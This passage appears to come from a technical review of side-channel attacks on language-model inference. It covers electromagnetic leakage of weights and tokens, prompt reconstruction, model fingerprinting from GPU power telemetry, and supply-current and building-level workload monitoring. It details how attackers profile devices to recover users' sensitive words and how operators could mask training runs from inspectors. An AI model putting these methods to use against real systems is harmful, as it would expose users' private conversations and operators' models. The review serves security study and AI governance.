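The far field begins where this difference has shrunk to a sixteenth of a wavelength, so r = 2D²/λ. The derivation covers only waves that arrive out of step because the source is large. Every source also has fields close to it that store energy instead of carrying it away, and their reach depends on the wavelength, however small the source is. For a 1 mm source, the formula would put the start of the far field at less than a fiftieth of a millimetre, well inside the source.

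A point about 1 cm from the centre of the 2.5 cm chip is also within the smallest sphere that encloses the chip. Capozzoli, Curcio and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of the Antenna Field Regions*, explain that the formula is only one of three conditions. The distance must also be much greater than both the size of the source and the wavelength, which is about 11.7 cm at 2,565 MHz. They describe relying on the formula alone as a misuse.

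For sources smaller than a third of a wavelength, such as the chip, they cite a working limit of 1.6 wavelengths, or about 19 cm. Both antenna positions are in the far field by this criterion, although the one at 25 cm is only about 6 cm beyond the limit. Stricter proposals in the same review put the boundary for a very small source at 5 or even 10 wavelengths, depending on which near-field effects must be negligible.

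Horvath and colleagues concede that the chip may not be what radiates. The result changes if the source is instead a larger structure, such as the circuit board or the metal of the cooler. For sources between a third of a wavelength and 2.5 wavelengths in size, Capozzoli and colleagues cite a rule that sets the distance at five times the source's size. A card 30 cm long is at the upper end of that range, and the rule gives 1.5 m, as the formula does.

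| Assumed source | Criterion | Start of far field | Antenna at 25 cm | Antenna at 100 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 2.5 cm | 2D²/λ alone | 1 cm | Far field | Far field |
| Chip, 2.5 cm | 1.6 wavelengths | 19 cm | Far field | Far field |
| Very small source | 5 wavelengths | 58 cm | Closer than far field | Far field |
| Very small source | 10 wavelengths | 1.17 m | Closer than far field | Closer than far field |
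| Card, 30 cm | 2D²/λ or 5D | 1.5 m | Closer than far field | Closer than far field |

The antenna received a signal at 100 cm through glass, without touching the card, whether that distance counts as near field or far field. The classification matters for predicting what an antenna would receive from further away. In the far field, received power falls with the square of the distance, so moving from 100 cm to 4 m would reduce it to a sixteenth. The near field doesn't follow such a simple rule. Comparing the two positions wouldn't show which rule applies, because the glass was present in only one of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of leakage at the distances tested, but it doesn't provide enough information to estimate the maximum range well.

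### Inputs and weights

Horvath and colleagues also ran the standard leakage test, which compares fixed with random inputs, on 50,000 traces at a batch size of 32. They found strong differences throughout the first layer. The batch contained 32 copies of the same input, so all the sequences changed together. A server normally batches different requests, and the effect of any one of them would be harder to detect. The test shows that the input influences the signal, but the researchers did not reconstruct any text from it.

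Horvath and colleagues tried to recover weights from 2 million traces, recorded 100 cm from the chip through glass. They recorded the signal 500 times for each of 4,000 inputs and averaged the recordings for each input. They targeted the eighth weight in each of three matrices used in the attention step, and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. This left 5,106 possible values, which they ranked by how well each predicted the measured signal. The correct value was at rank 0, the top of the list, for one matrix, and at ranks 4 and 11 for the others. A random guess would reach rank 11 or better only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal clearly contains information about the weights. But they tested only three weights and identified only one outright. Without the seven known weights, the attacker might have to search up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion,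 for each weight. That calculation also requires holding part of the input fixed, which is difficult with a language model. They conclude that weight leakage is observable at a distance but that exploiting it is not yet practical.

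## Near-field experiments on a small computer

A magnetic probe held against a circuit board can pick up finer detail than an antenna beside a graphics card. Alhalawani and colleagues placed one on the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, opposite the processor, and recorded the signal while the board generated text with Llama 3.2 1B. The model's layers were visible in the recordings, and neural networks trained on the recordings could often identify the word the model was about to produce.

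### What is visible without machine learning

An observer can read the length of a five-token reply directly from its plot, which shows one prefill window and four decode windows.

Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) had already reported the effect of reply length on the same type of board in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*. They ran Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, and published two traces. The trace with more output tokens was longer. Neither group reports an error rate for counting tokens.

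In a closer view of a single decode step, Alhalawani and colleagues identify a short section for looking up the input token, 16 similar blocks for the model's 16 layers, the final rescaling and then the output layer. The layers can therefore be counted, which Horvath and colleagues did not demonstrate with their antenna.

However, the researchers already knew that the model had 16 layers, and they had added code to mark the stages of the computation. They did not ask anyone to count the layers of an unknown model, and their evidence is a plot of one token. They give a duration only for the output layer, so the ratio of that duration to an ordinary layer's, which could help identify a model, remains unmeasured.

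### Why the output layer's signal depends on the word

In the output layer, only the hidden state h changes from one token to the next, so any signal differences from this computation must be due to h. The software rounds h to 8-bit integers before multiplying, and different integers make different transistors switch.

The effect of one multiplication would be far too small to see. The recording of the output layer has about 11.25 million samples, one for every three clock cycles, and each sample covers about 23 multiplications on average. But the layer uses the same hidden state of 2,048 numbers to score each of the 128,256 tokens. Any pattern that the hidden state causes can recur many thousands of times within the layer's 22.5 ms, which may be why the method works on a single recording. Horvath and colleagues, by contrast, averaged 500 recordings for each input when they looked for weights.

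At this point the software has not yet chosen the token. If the scores computed from the hidden state put one token far above the rest, the software will almost certainly choose it. If several tokens have similar scores, a random draw decides between them, and the output layer's signal cannot show the result. The choice does affect the next decode step, because the chosen token is its input. Liu and colleagues compared traces of that next step after Qwen2-0.5B had produced either "H" or "Sad", the first tokens of "Happiness" and "Sadness". In a t-test, the difference between the two groups of traces exceeded the usual threshold of 4.5. This is evidence of leakage for one pair of tokens, but the researchers did not try to identify an unknown token.

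Alhalawani and colleagues hid parts of each recording from their trained classifier to find where in the output layer the information sits. Hiding a single region below 150 MHz in the middle third of the window could reduce the classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. Hiding the beginning or end of the window made little difference. A second method, which highlights the parts of an input that most influence a network's answer, identified the same region.

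The researchers say the processor loads weights at the beginning, multiplies in the middle and converts the results at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the matrix, which at about 215 megabytes is far too large for the caches of a processor of this kind. The processor therefore has to fetch most of the weights as it multiplies. If all the multiplication happened in the middle third, the board would have to read about 29 GB/s, three times its average over the whole window. The two methods provide good evidence of which part of the recording the classifier uses, but they don't establish what the processor was doing then.

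### Choosing among fifty known words

The main data set contains 120,750 recordings of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression", with 2,415 recordings of each. Alhalawani and colleagues always used the same prompt to make the model produce a particular word: "Say the words 'hello {W}' and nothing else, with no punctuation." The reply was "hello" followed by the chosen word, so the word was always the second token.

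About 70% of the recordings were used for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing. The classifier identified the correct word in 97.2% of the 18,113 test recordings, compared with 2% for random guessing. The correct word was among its top five guesses in 99.95% of them.

The success depended heavily on how the researchers presented the signal. Networks that received the raw samples were right only 5 to 7% of the time, even with more than a billion weights. The successful classifier was a modified ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. It received a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment. In a smaller trial with 30 words, this combination reached 98.3%, while no network that started without such training exceeded 24%. A failed attempt with one type of network is therefore weak evidence that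 a device doesn't leak.

The 97.2% result comes from unusually uniform recordings. With a fixed prompt and a fixed word, the model computes the same hidden state every time. The classifier had to distinguish 50 fixed computations and had seen each one well over a thousand times in training. In a normal conversation, the model would produce "cancer" from a different hidden state in almost every sentence.

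Alhalawani and colleagues don't say whether they alternated between words when recording. If they recorded all the examples of one word before starting on the next, slow changes in temperature or probe position could have helped the classifier tell the words apart. But such changes would probably affect the whole recording, and the classifier relied mainly on the middle of it.

A classifier of this kind always picks a word from its list, even when the correct word isn't on it. When the researchers tested it on unlisted words, it was less confident about random English words and frequent words, but often as confident about unlisted medical terms as about listed words. They suggest that an attacker could use high confidence as a sign of a medical conversation. How well that would work depends on the number of false alarms, which they don't report. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, of which five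 are on the list, and the classifier is wrongly confident about 2% of the others. It would report about ten words that the model never produced along with the five real ones.

### Ranking the whole vocabulary

To remove the limit of 50 answers, Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to estimate the hidden state itself. It takes in the spectrogram and returns 2,048 numbers, the estimate ĥ. Multiplying this by the published output matrix,

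ẑ = W · ĥ

gives an estimated score for all 128,256 tokens, which the researchers then ranked. The method needs no list of candidate words and can in principle find a word that was absent from the training recordings. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, and Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, recovered tokens by monitoring the processor's caches, which requires a program on the same machine.

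For new recordings of the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first among about 128,000 tokens in 94.3% of cases. However, only the 50 profiled words were ever correct answers in this test, and the network had seen only 50 different hidden states during training. It could do well by recognising which of those states had caused the signal and returning that state, which is similar to choosing among 50 words.

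The same network did far worse on 25 words that the researchers had left out of training, which are a better test of the method. The median rank of the correct token for these words was 1,327, and the token was in the top 100 in 11.8% of recordings. This is still much better than chance, which would give a median rank of about 64,000.

Part of the problem was that the hidden states of different words point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The network could therefore get close to most hidden states by learning what they had in common. Alhalawani and colleagues subtracted the average state before training and added it back afterwards, so that the network learned mainly the differences. The median rank improved to 443. For the unseen word "clinic", the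 highest-ranked tokens were now related words such as "doctor" and "patient".

The training objective had measured how close the estimate was to the true hidden state. They then replaced it with cross-entropy, which rewarded a high score for the correct token relative to the scores of all the others. They also added a margin, which penalised the highest-scoring wrong token.

| Training method | Correct token in top 5 | Correct token in top 100 | Median rank |
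|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true state | Not reported | 11.8% | 1,327 |
| Similarity, average subtracted | 2.6% | 28.7% | 443 |
| Margin against the best wrong token | 7.3% | 28.2% | 365 |
| Cross-entropy over all tokens | 0.0% | 63.8% | 55 |
| Cross-entropy with the margin | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54 |

All the figures in the table are for the 25 unseen words. The best method placed the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of recordings but essentially never in the top five. An eavesdropper would get a list of a hundred candidates, with the right one usually in the lower half. The 94.3% and the 67% come from networks trained in different ways, and Alhalawani and colleagues do not report any one network that achieved both.

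The median rank may be just above 50 because of how the network was trained. Training rewarded it only for giving high scores to the 50 profiled words, so these words may fill the top of the list whatever the model produces, with the correct unseen word just below them. This would explain why the correct word was so often in the top 100 but never in the top five. The researchers don't show which words ranked higher, so this remains a guess.

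It is also unclear how much of the 67% comes from the signal. The profiled words concern health and privacy, and unseen words from the same field ranked higher than others. A network that didn't use the trace and always returned a typical health-related state would also rank many medical terms highly. Alhalawani and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a network.

The result is also uncertain because the experiment used only 25 words. All recordings of a word repeat the same computation, so hundreds of recordings of one word provide little evidence of how the method would perform on another. If 17 of the 25 words always reached the top 100 and the rest never did, the result would be 68%, but the true rate for similar words could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%.

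### How many recordings the profile needs

Both methods need only one recording of the target computation, but the attacker must first make many recordings of known words. Alhalawani and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the number of known-word recordings.

| Training recordings per word | Choosing among 50 words | Correct token first among 128,256 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
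| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

For the profiled words, a few hundred recordings per word are enough to choose among 50 candidates. The method that estimates the hidden state fails completely with 250 recordings per word and needs about 2,000 to reach a similar accuracy.

At 500 recordings per word, a profile of 10,000 words would require 5 million recordings, about 40 times as many as in the experiment. Good performance on unseen words would make most of these recordings unnecessary, so the weak results for the 25 unseen words tested matter a great deal for recovering ordinary text.

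Errors also accumulate over a sentence. A network that identified each word with 94.3% accuracy would get ten words in a row right about 56% of the time, if its errors were independent. An eavesdropper could correct some mistakes by choosing words that make sense together, but Alhalawani and colleagues tested only single words.

### The same word in a different context

The hidden state represents all the text so far, so a word's signal could change completely when the prompt changes. To check this, Alhalawani and colleagues had the model produce the same 50 words in response to 17 differently worded prompts and compared the 849 resulting hidden states (the model refused one request). The average cosine similarity was 0.822 for the same word with different prompts, 0.712 for different words with the same prompt, and 0.596 when both differed.

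The word therefore influences the hidden state somewhat more than the prompt does. If an attacker profiled the words with one prompt and the victim used another, the new hidden state would, on average, be closer to the profiled state of the same word than to those of other words. This makes it plausible that the method would work with other prompts.

But the researchers measured these similarities between hidden states that they read out in software. They don't report how accurately their networks recognised words from the electromagnetic signal when the prompt differed from the training prompt. All 17 prompts also asked the model to repeat a word. The hidden states that lead to "cancer" in letters, medical advice and fiction probably vary much more.

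### Can the signal reveal the prompt?

The study's most far-reaching claim is that the signal reveals what the user asked. The claim relies on the fact that the model computes the hidden state from the entire prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts lead to different internal states in language models of this type, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovers up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2.

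Both results assume exact hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski had one for each position in the prompt, whereas Alhalawani and colleagues had only an estimate of a single state. Two prompts can produce different states so close together that a small error in the estimate makes them impossible to tell apart.

Even one exact hidden state is often not enough to recover a prompt in practice. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, which contain practically the same information as the hidden state. With the probabilities from one step of Llama 2 Chat, they exactly recovered 24.3% of prompts that resembled the training data, but only 3.2% of a set of programming requests and 1.5% of a set of conversations. With 64 steps, the rates rose to 51.1%,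 60.5% and 13.0%. An eavesdropper could also record many steps of a reply, but Alhalawani and colleagues used one.

Alhalawani and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, to turn the estimated state into text. The training data was about 2.55 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, which they produced in software without any recordings. Most of the prompts came from public collections of instructions, questions and conversations, and the researchers generated 136,000 more by inserting different words into fixed sentences. They left the 17 prompts used in their own experiments out of the training data.

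They then tested the system on 1,024 prompts, using hidden states estimated from the electromagnetic signal. The reconstructed prompt contained the correct keyword 88.7% of the time. Numerical representations of the reconstructed and original prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82. For example, when the prompt asked the model to say "hello coping", the system returned "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." When the word was "sadness", it returned the same sentence with "sleep" instead.

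The keyword result adds little to the earlier experiments. The researchers prompted the model to output the keyword and recorded the signal just before it did, when the hidden state gives the keyword a high score. Ranking the tokens directly had already found the correct one in 94.3% of recordings, so reconstructing a prompt first was, if anything, less accurate.

The test also does not establish that the rest of the prompt came from the signal. All 1,024 prompts had the form "Say the words 'hello {W}'" with the same ending, and differed only in the word {W}. The network that estimated the hidden states had trained only on recordings of such prompts. Its estimates would therefore tend to contain whatever the hidden states for those prompts have in common, including the request to repeat something and the word "hello", even if the victim had asked for something else. T5's output may reflect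 the prompt used in training, with only the keyword coming from the new recording.

The similarity of 0.82 is difficult to interpret without a comparison. Nazir and colleagues chose not to report this measure because very high values in earlier studies suggested that it no longer separated good reconstructions from poor ones. Alhalawani and colleagues don't say what similarity a constant guess, such as a request to say "hello" and a randomly chosen word, would reach.

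A convincing test would use prompts that ask for different things and whose sensitive words don't appear in the reply during the recording. For example, if a user described an HIV diagnosis and asked for help with a letter, the reply might begin with "Dear". The system would then have to find "HIV" in a hidden state that mainly leads to "Dear". The experiment doesn't test whether this would work.

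### Trigger, clock and measurement session

The researchers used their own version of the software, which sent an electrical signal through one of the board's pins to mark the relevant part of the computation. This signal, which an eavesdropper would not have, let them cut each recording precisely to the output layer. Alhalawani and colleagues say an attacker could instead find the right section by comparing the recording with a known pattern. They did not test this, but the visible structure of the decode steps makes it plausible.

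The alignment might not need to be very exact. The researchers reduced each spectrogram to 256 by 256 pixels, so an error of about 0.09 ms would shift the image by only one pixel. When Liu and colleagues deliberately shifted recordings of image-recognition networks, their classifier still worked but was noticeably less accurate. Neither study shows how a shift would affect word recognition.

Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz to keep the duration of the output layer stable. They acknowledge that processors normally change their clock speed with load and temperature, and suggest more specialised measurement equipment. Faster equipment would provide enough samples at a higher clock speed, but the signal would still change. If the clock sped up, many features of the spectrogram would move to higher frequencies and follow each other more quickly, and the network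 might not recognise them. An attacker could profile the board at several clock speeds, but this would require more recordings. Liu and colleagues had slowed the same type of board to 300 MHz because of their oscilloscope's limits, so 1,500 MHz was already considerably closer to normal use.

An attacker would train the network on one board and then measure another, where even a slight difference in the probe's position could also change the signal. Alhalawani and colleagues describe only one target board, and they took the test recordings from the same data set as the training recordings. To account for differences between measurement sessions, they propose collecting the training recordings in several sessions and under different conditions.

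Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a new measurement session need not greatly reduce accuracy. They trained a classifier on signals from an image-recognition network running on a programmable chip, then took the measurement setup apart and mounted it again. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. However, that classifier had to distinguish ten types of image on the same device, so the result may not carry over to 50 words or to a different board.

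## Power and temperature readings

Power and temperature readings are much coarser than an electromagnetic trace but easier to collect. On Nvidia graphics cards, any program can usually get them through the NVML library or the nvidia-smi command, without administrator rights.

### What the built-in sensor leaves out

*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports tests of more than 70 Nvidia cards. The researchers ran a load that rose and fell every 20 ms and recorded how long each power reading stayed the same. A V100 card typically updated its reading every 20 ms, and an A100 every 101 ms. A program that checks more often gets the same number again. The radio receiver that Horvath and colleagues used would take about 400,000 samples between two A100 updates.

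Many readings are also averages. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's software typically returned only averaged power until an update in May 2023 added instantaneous readings, and even these change only about ten times a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, give a formula for what averaging does. If the power varies f times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of the variation that remains is

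|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Decode steps that take 25.5 ms repeat about 39 times a second, and averaging power readings over 100 ms leaves only 2% of the periodic variation the steps cause. If the steps take exactly 25 ms, each average covers four full steps and the variation disappears.

The readings can also be wrong by a few per cent. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia's figure of ±5%, which is 35 W for an H100 at its 700 W limit. A constant error matters little when the observer compares traces from one card, but it can distort a comparison with a profile recorded on another.

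### Energy as a clue to the model and its settings

Slow power readings are good enough to add up the energy of a long run. Niu and colleagues used them this way on servers with four H100 cards each, running models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Their results show how each of many settings affects the energy per token.

| Change | Effect on energy per token |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 70 billion weights instead of 1 billion | 7.3 times as much |
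| Prompts of 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000, Llama 3 70B | About 3 times as much |
| Batch size of 256 instead of 32, Llama 3 70B | About 25% less |
| 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit, Llama 3 405B | About 30% less |
| vLLM or TensorRT-LLM instead of Hugging Face's Transformers software | 25–40% less |

In the figures Niu and colleagues report, a model with 70 times as many weights used only 7.3 times the energy. Energy therefore rose more slowly than the number of weights, although they describe it as rising faster.

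Long prompts increase the share of energy that goes into prefill, and large batches increase decode's share. Of the four programs tested, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM used about three times as much energy in prefill as the other two, although they needed less energy per token overall than Transformers. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a short phase can use little energy even if it draws a lot of power. Kimpson and colleagues, citing measurements by Patel and colleagues, describe prefill as a brief phase that draws more power than decode.

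An observer could estimate how many tokens a machine generated by dividing the energy of the run by the energy per token. This works only if the energy per token was measured with the same settings as the target's. Someone who measured it on a model with 16-bit weights would estimate about 700 tokens for every 1,000 that an 8-bit version produced. An observer who doesn't know the settings also can't tell from the energy whether the model is small or is a larger one that the operator has made more efficient.

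### Recognising a model from a neighbouring virtual machine

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses power and temperature readings to identify models. It assumes that an observer rents part of a graphics card in a data centre while a victim runs a model on another part. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) technology can divide a card's memory and computing units among several virtual machines, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card. The observer reads these sensors from their own virtual machine.

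The first experiment used a laptop graphics card, the GTX 1660 Ti, to run a small translation model that the researchers had trained. The model had one encoder layer, which reads the source sentence, and one decoder layer, which writes the translation. The card drew about 6 W while the encoder ran. Power then climbed in steps to about 20 W while the decoder produced one word after another. With more layers, power rose in more steps and reached about 30 W.

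Chaudhuri and colleagues planned to take 10 or 100 readings a second, but the traces were too short to show a pattern, so they settled on 7. A lower rate doesn't make a computation last longer, and they don't explain what else changed. In later experiments, they repeated the inference continuously, which solves the problem of short traces.

Those experiments used an A40, a data-centre card. Each trace lasted two minutes and contained about 840 power readings and as many temperature readings. The researchers recorded 100 traces per model and used 80% to train a small neural network and the rest to test it.

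| Models tested | What the network had to choose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custom language models | 8, 12, 16 or 32 attention heads | 100% |
| Four of these, with 16 heads | 12, 24, 32 or 48 layers | 96.25% |
| Eight published language models | T5, MarianMT, Meta or Google family | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Four T5 models | Number of attention heads | 100% |
| Two Meta translation models | Number of layers | 100% |
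| Eight published image-recognition models | Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft family | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |

Half of the published language models belonged to the T5 family, so a network that always output "T5" would have been right 50% of the time. The accuracy of 89% is well above that. With another program running a matrix multiplication on the same card, the network still identified the family in 89.25% of cases on average.

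However, every model in the test was also in the profiling set. Each of the four T5 models has a different number of attention heads, so the network can get the number right just by recognising which model is running, perhaps from its overall size or speed. The researchers did not test a model outside the profiling set, which they would have needed to do to show that telemetry reveals the number of heads itself. Their results are good evidence that an observer can pick out the running model from a short list of known ones.

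The researchers used power and temperature readings together and gave no separate accuracy for each, so it is unclear how much the temperature readings contributed. Temperature did rise faster with larger models, as expected if they draw more power. The researchers let the card cool to 28 °C before each trace, but on a busy server the starting temperature depends on what the card was doing before.

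Chaudhuri and colleagues then used the recovered numbers of layers and heads to build a copy of a MarianMT translation model. The copy's translations closely matched the original's, scoring 93.5 out of 100 for similarity. The telemetry had not revealed the width of the feed-forward part, but varying it between 512 and 2,048 barely changed the score. They don't report results for a copy with the wrong number of layers or heads, so we can't tell how much the recovered numbers helped.

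### What carries over to decoder-only models

*Energon* covers translation and other text models with an encoder and a decoder, as well as encoder-only image-recognition models. Most of today's large language models, including Llama, have only a decoder. Their layers process the prompt in prefill and the same layers generate the reply in decode, so these models have no direct equivalent of the jump from 6 W to 20 W. Because prefill draws more power than decode, the power trace of a decoder-only model would probably start high and then fall.

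The staircase in the power readings is also unlikely to appear in models with a key-value cache. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute it to the growing text that the decoder processes for each new word. With a cache, the model processes only the newest token, so its decode steps get only slightly longer as the text grows. Part of the staircase may also come from the sensor, since an averaged reading climbs gradually when the true power jumps.

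Power differences between models of different sizes probably do carry over, and an observer could likewise use them by comparing whole traces with a profile. But Chaudhuri and colleagues ran each model under a constant load. On a real server, batch size and prompt length change from minute to minute, and Niu and colleagues found that both can considerably change the energy per token. Nvidia, which the researchers informed before publication, advises operators to disable telemetry in security-sensitive uses such as MIG.

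### Estimating a user's age from the duration of a batch

Telemetry can also reveal something about content, but only under very favourable conditions. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, in which some layers have no key-value cache. These layers summarise the whole conversation in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token.

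Fu and colleagues first read the state directly in software to find out what it retains. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented conversations containing private facts, then trained a classifier on 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers. For people who were not in the training data, the classifier identified one private fact, with four possible values, 84 to 89% of the time. After 24 more turns about public topics, its accuracy was still 42%, compared with 21% for control conversations in which the researchers had replaced the fact. They also used the state to estimate the ages of 300 fictional authors after the model had read their comments. The average error was 6.6 years, versus 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

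In the telemetry experiment, the observer couldn't read the state and had only power readings from an A100 card. The victim used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a hybrid model that also has mixture-of-experts layers. For a single reply, the duration of a step doesn't show which experts the model chose, so Fu and colleagues controlled what else was in the batch.

They combined the victim's conversation with 15 copies of a reference conversation and had the model process the same eight public tokens in all 16. The 15 copies always choose the same experts, six for each token in each of the model's 40 layers, which makes 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 expert computations. The victim's conversation adds one more for each expert that it chooses and the copies do not. If there are Z of these, the total is

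1,920 + Z

For 32 test conversations, Z was between 209 and 465. The additional work makes the batch take longer. The observer measures the extra time by finding when the card's power drops and subtracting the time for a batch that contains only the reference conversation. The difference averaged about 1.1 seconds over 32 repetitions. Fu and colleagues read the power every 20 ms, but a sensor that updates every 101 ms would also be fast enough to detect this difference.

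The observer repeats the measurement with four reference conversations and estimates the author's age from the four time differences. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of this on 60 fictional authors. In one, only the recurrent state came from the author's text. In the other, the batch used everything the model normally stores about a conversation, including the key-value cache.

| Method | Average error, recurrent state only | Average error, full conversation |
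|---|---|---|
| Power readings | 7.78 years | 9.64 years |
| Expert choices read directly in software | 7.56 years | 8.32 years |
| Power readings of reference batches only | 11.35 years | 11.02 years |
| Always guessing the median age | 11.33 years | 11.33 years |

The readings clearly contain information about the author, since the error returned to about 11 years when the batch contained only reference conversations. But an average error of 9.64 years is only 15% better than guessing the median. The evidence for the full-conversation version is weaker, because a gain this large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time and the researchers tested both versions on the same 60 authors.

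The attack needed many repetitions of the eight tokens. With only the recurrent state, each measurement repeated them 28 times and took 40 seconds. Each author required eight measurements, four with their own conversation and four with only reference conversations, which took more than five minutes in total. The whole experiment, including 24 other authors for calibration, took about seven and a half hours. With the full conversation, each measurement used 20 repetitions.

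The access requirements are a greater obstacle. The observer has to make the service repeatedly continue the victim's private conversation from the same saved point, alongside conversations the observer chooses. Fu and colleagues built a service that allowed this, but the operator of an ordinary chat service has no reason to let one customer continue another's conversation. The assumption about telemetry is more realistic. In a separate test, Fu's team confirmed that a program without administrator rights, confined to one MIG partition of an A100, could read the power draw of the whole card.

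The study is about recurrent states, but an ordinary mixture-of-experts model might leak in the same way, because the choice of experts depends on everything the model has stored about the conversation, which can include a key-value cache.

### Reading private facts from a test chip

Fu and colleagues also ran a power experiment without telemetry. They programmed a small test board to perform one operation from Qwen3.5-2B, multiplying the model's recurrent state by a list of coefficients to read it. They recorded the board's power 40 million times a second. The steps always ran in the same order, so any difference in power between conversations had to come from the numbers being multiplied.

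Each conversation contained two private facts with four possible values each, so a random guess would get both right for about 4 people in 64. The classifier got both right for 40 of 64 people who were not in its training data, compared with 5 in a control that replaced the state with public data. The coefficients also depend on the conversation, so a second test used the same coefficients for everyone. The classifier then got both facts right for 34 of 64 people, again compared with 5 in the control.

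Each of the four test blocks averaged 25 executions, and the chip repeated every part of the calculation 64 times within each execution, although the paper describes this as recovery from one complete read of the state. A graphics card would normally perform the operation once per token, alongside much other work. The experiment confirms that the values in a recurrent state affect power consumption, but not that an observer could recover them from a complete model in normal operation.

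### A current probe on the supply cable

A probe on a graphics card's supply cable avoids the delays and averaging of telemetry. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200. The coil responds to changes in current and can be fitted without cutting the cable. The researchers wanted to know whether an inspector could check what a card is doing without trusting its operator, who could falsify telemetry.

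Each recording of the card lasted five seconds, at 10 million samples a second. The card was either training or running one of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, or doing one of 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models it hadn't seen. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55% of the recordings.

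The very high sampling rate was unnecessary. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy hardly fell when the researchers kept only one sample in 256. That still leaves about 39,000 samples a second, almost 4,000 times as many as typical telemetry provides.

Training can be distinguished from inference by a brief drop in power during the optimiser update, which changes the model's weights. The power drops because this step mostly moves data in memory, and inference has no such step. An operator can make the drop harder to find by training only a small set of additional weights and running inference between updates. With these changes, the original classifier detected training in only 30 to 74% of cases, but a rule based specifically on the drop raised this to at least 90%.

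Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of card and coil to test whether forbidden work could be recognised without examples of it. He recorded a small language model with 168 million weights for 23.4 hours, then fitted a statistical model to the prefill, decode and idle periods so that it would flag anything that didn't resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, but only 0.6% of those with normal decoding.

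In one of his tests, the statistical model, trained only on decoding, flagged every prefill window and every idle window as different. The supply current can therefore be used to distinguish the two phases of text generation. But each window contained five seconds of the same kind of work, whereas the prefill of a single request often takes a fraction of a second. The test doesn't show whether an observer could find the boundary between prefill and decoding in one reply.

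The method depends heavily on clean reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to fit the statistical model and another to choose the alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle periods, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden training episodes. It had detected all of them with complete recordings.

Neither study tried to count tokens, estimate a batch size or recover text. No published experiment appears to have done this with a probe on the supply cable of a graphics card running a large language model. Each study used a single card, so it is unclear how well a profile would transfer to another card.

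### Racks and whole buildings

No published study appears to have used a meter on a real rack or building to distinguish training from inference. The evidence consists of measurements that suggest this should be possible and a simulation that tests a method.

Large training runs are easier to notice from a distance because all the cards calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time, so their power fluctuations add up. If N servers fluctuated independently, the standard deviation of their total power would grow only with √N. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of 2 to 16 servers, each with four H100 cards, while adapting Llama 2 70B to a new task. The standard deviation grew linearly with the number of servers, as expected if the servers work in step, although slow changes during start-up also contributed to it. The researchers added up software readings taken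 ten times a second rather than using a rack meter, and they simulated the power curves for whole buildings.

Vercellino and colleagues also summarise a study by Patel and colleagues, who measured power in cloud data centres at several levels, including racks and rows of racks. Training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power because its peaks coincide, while inference left about 21% unused. Patel and colleagues were looking for spare capacity, not for a way to identify an unknown load.

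Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the detection of training runs from a building's power use. In their model, a training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which produces a regular rhythm in the building's power. The rhythm drifts because the cards have to wait for the slowest one, so a search for a fixed frequency soon fails. Their method divides the recording into overlapping 16-second sections and looks for a rhythm that changes frequency only gradually from one section to the next. It detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

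A fairly simple meter would be enough for this, as long as it took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second would erase a rhythm of exactly one cycle per second, because each average would cover a whole cycle.

An operator who varied the amount of work in each training step could hide up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, varying the work this way also took roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

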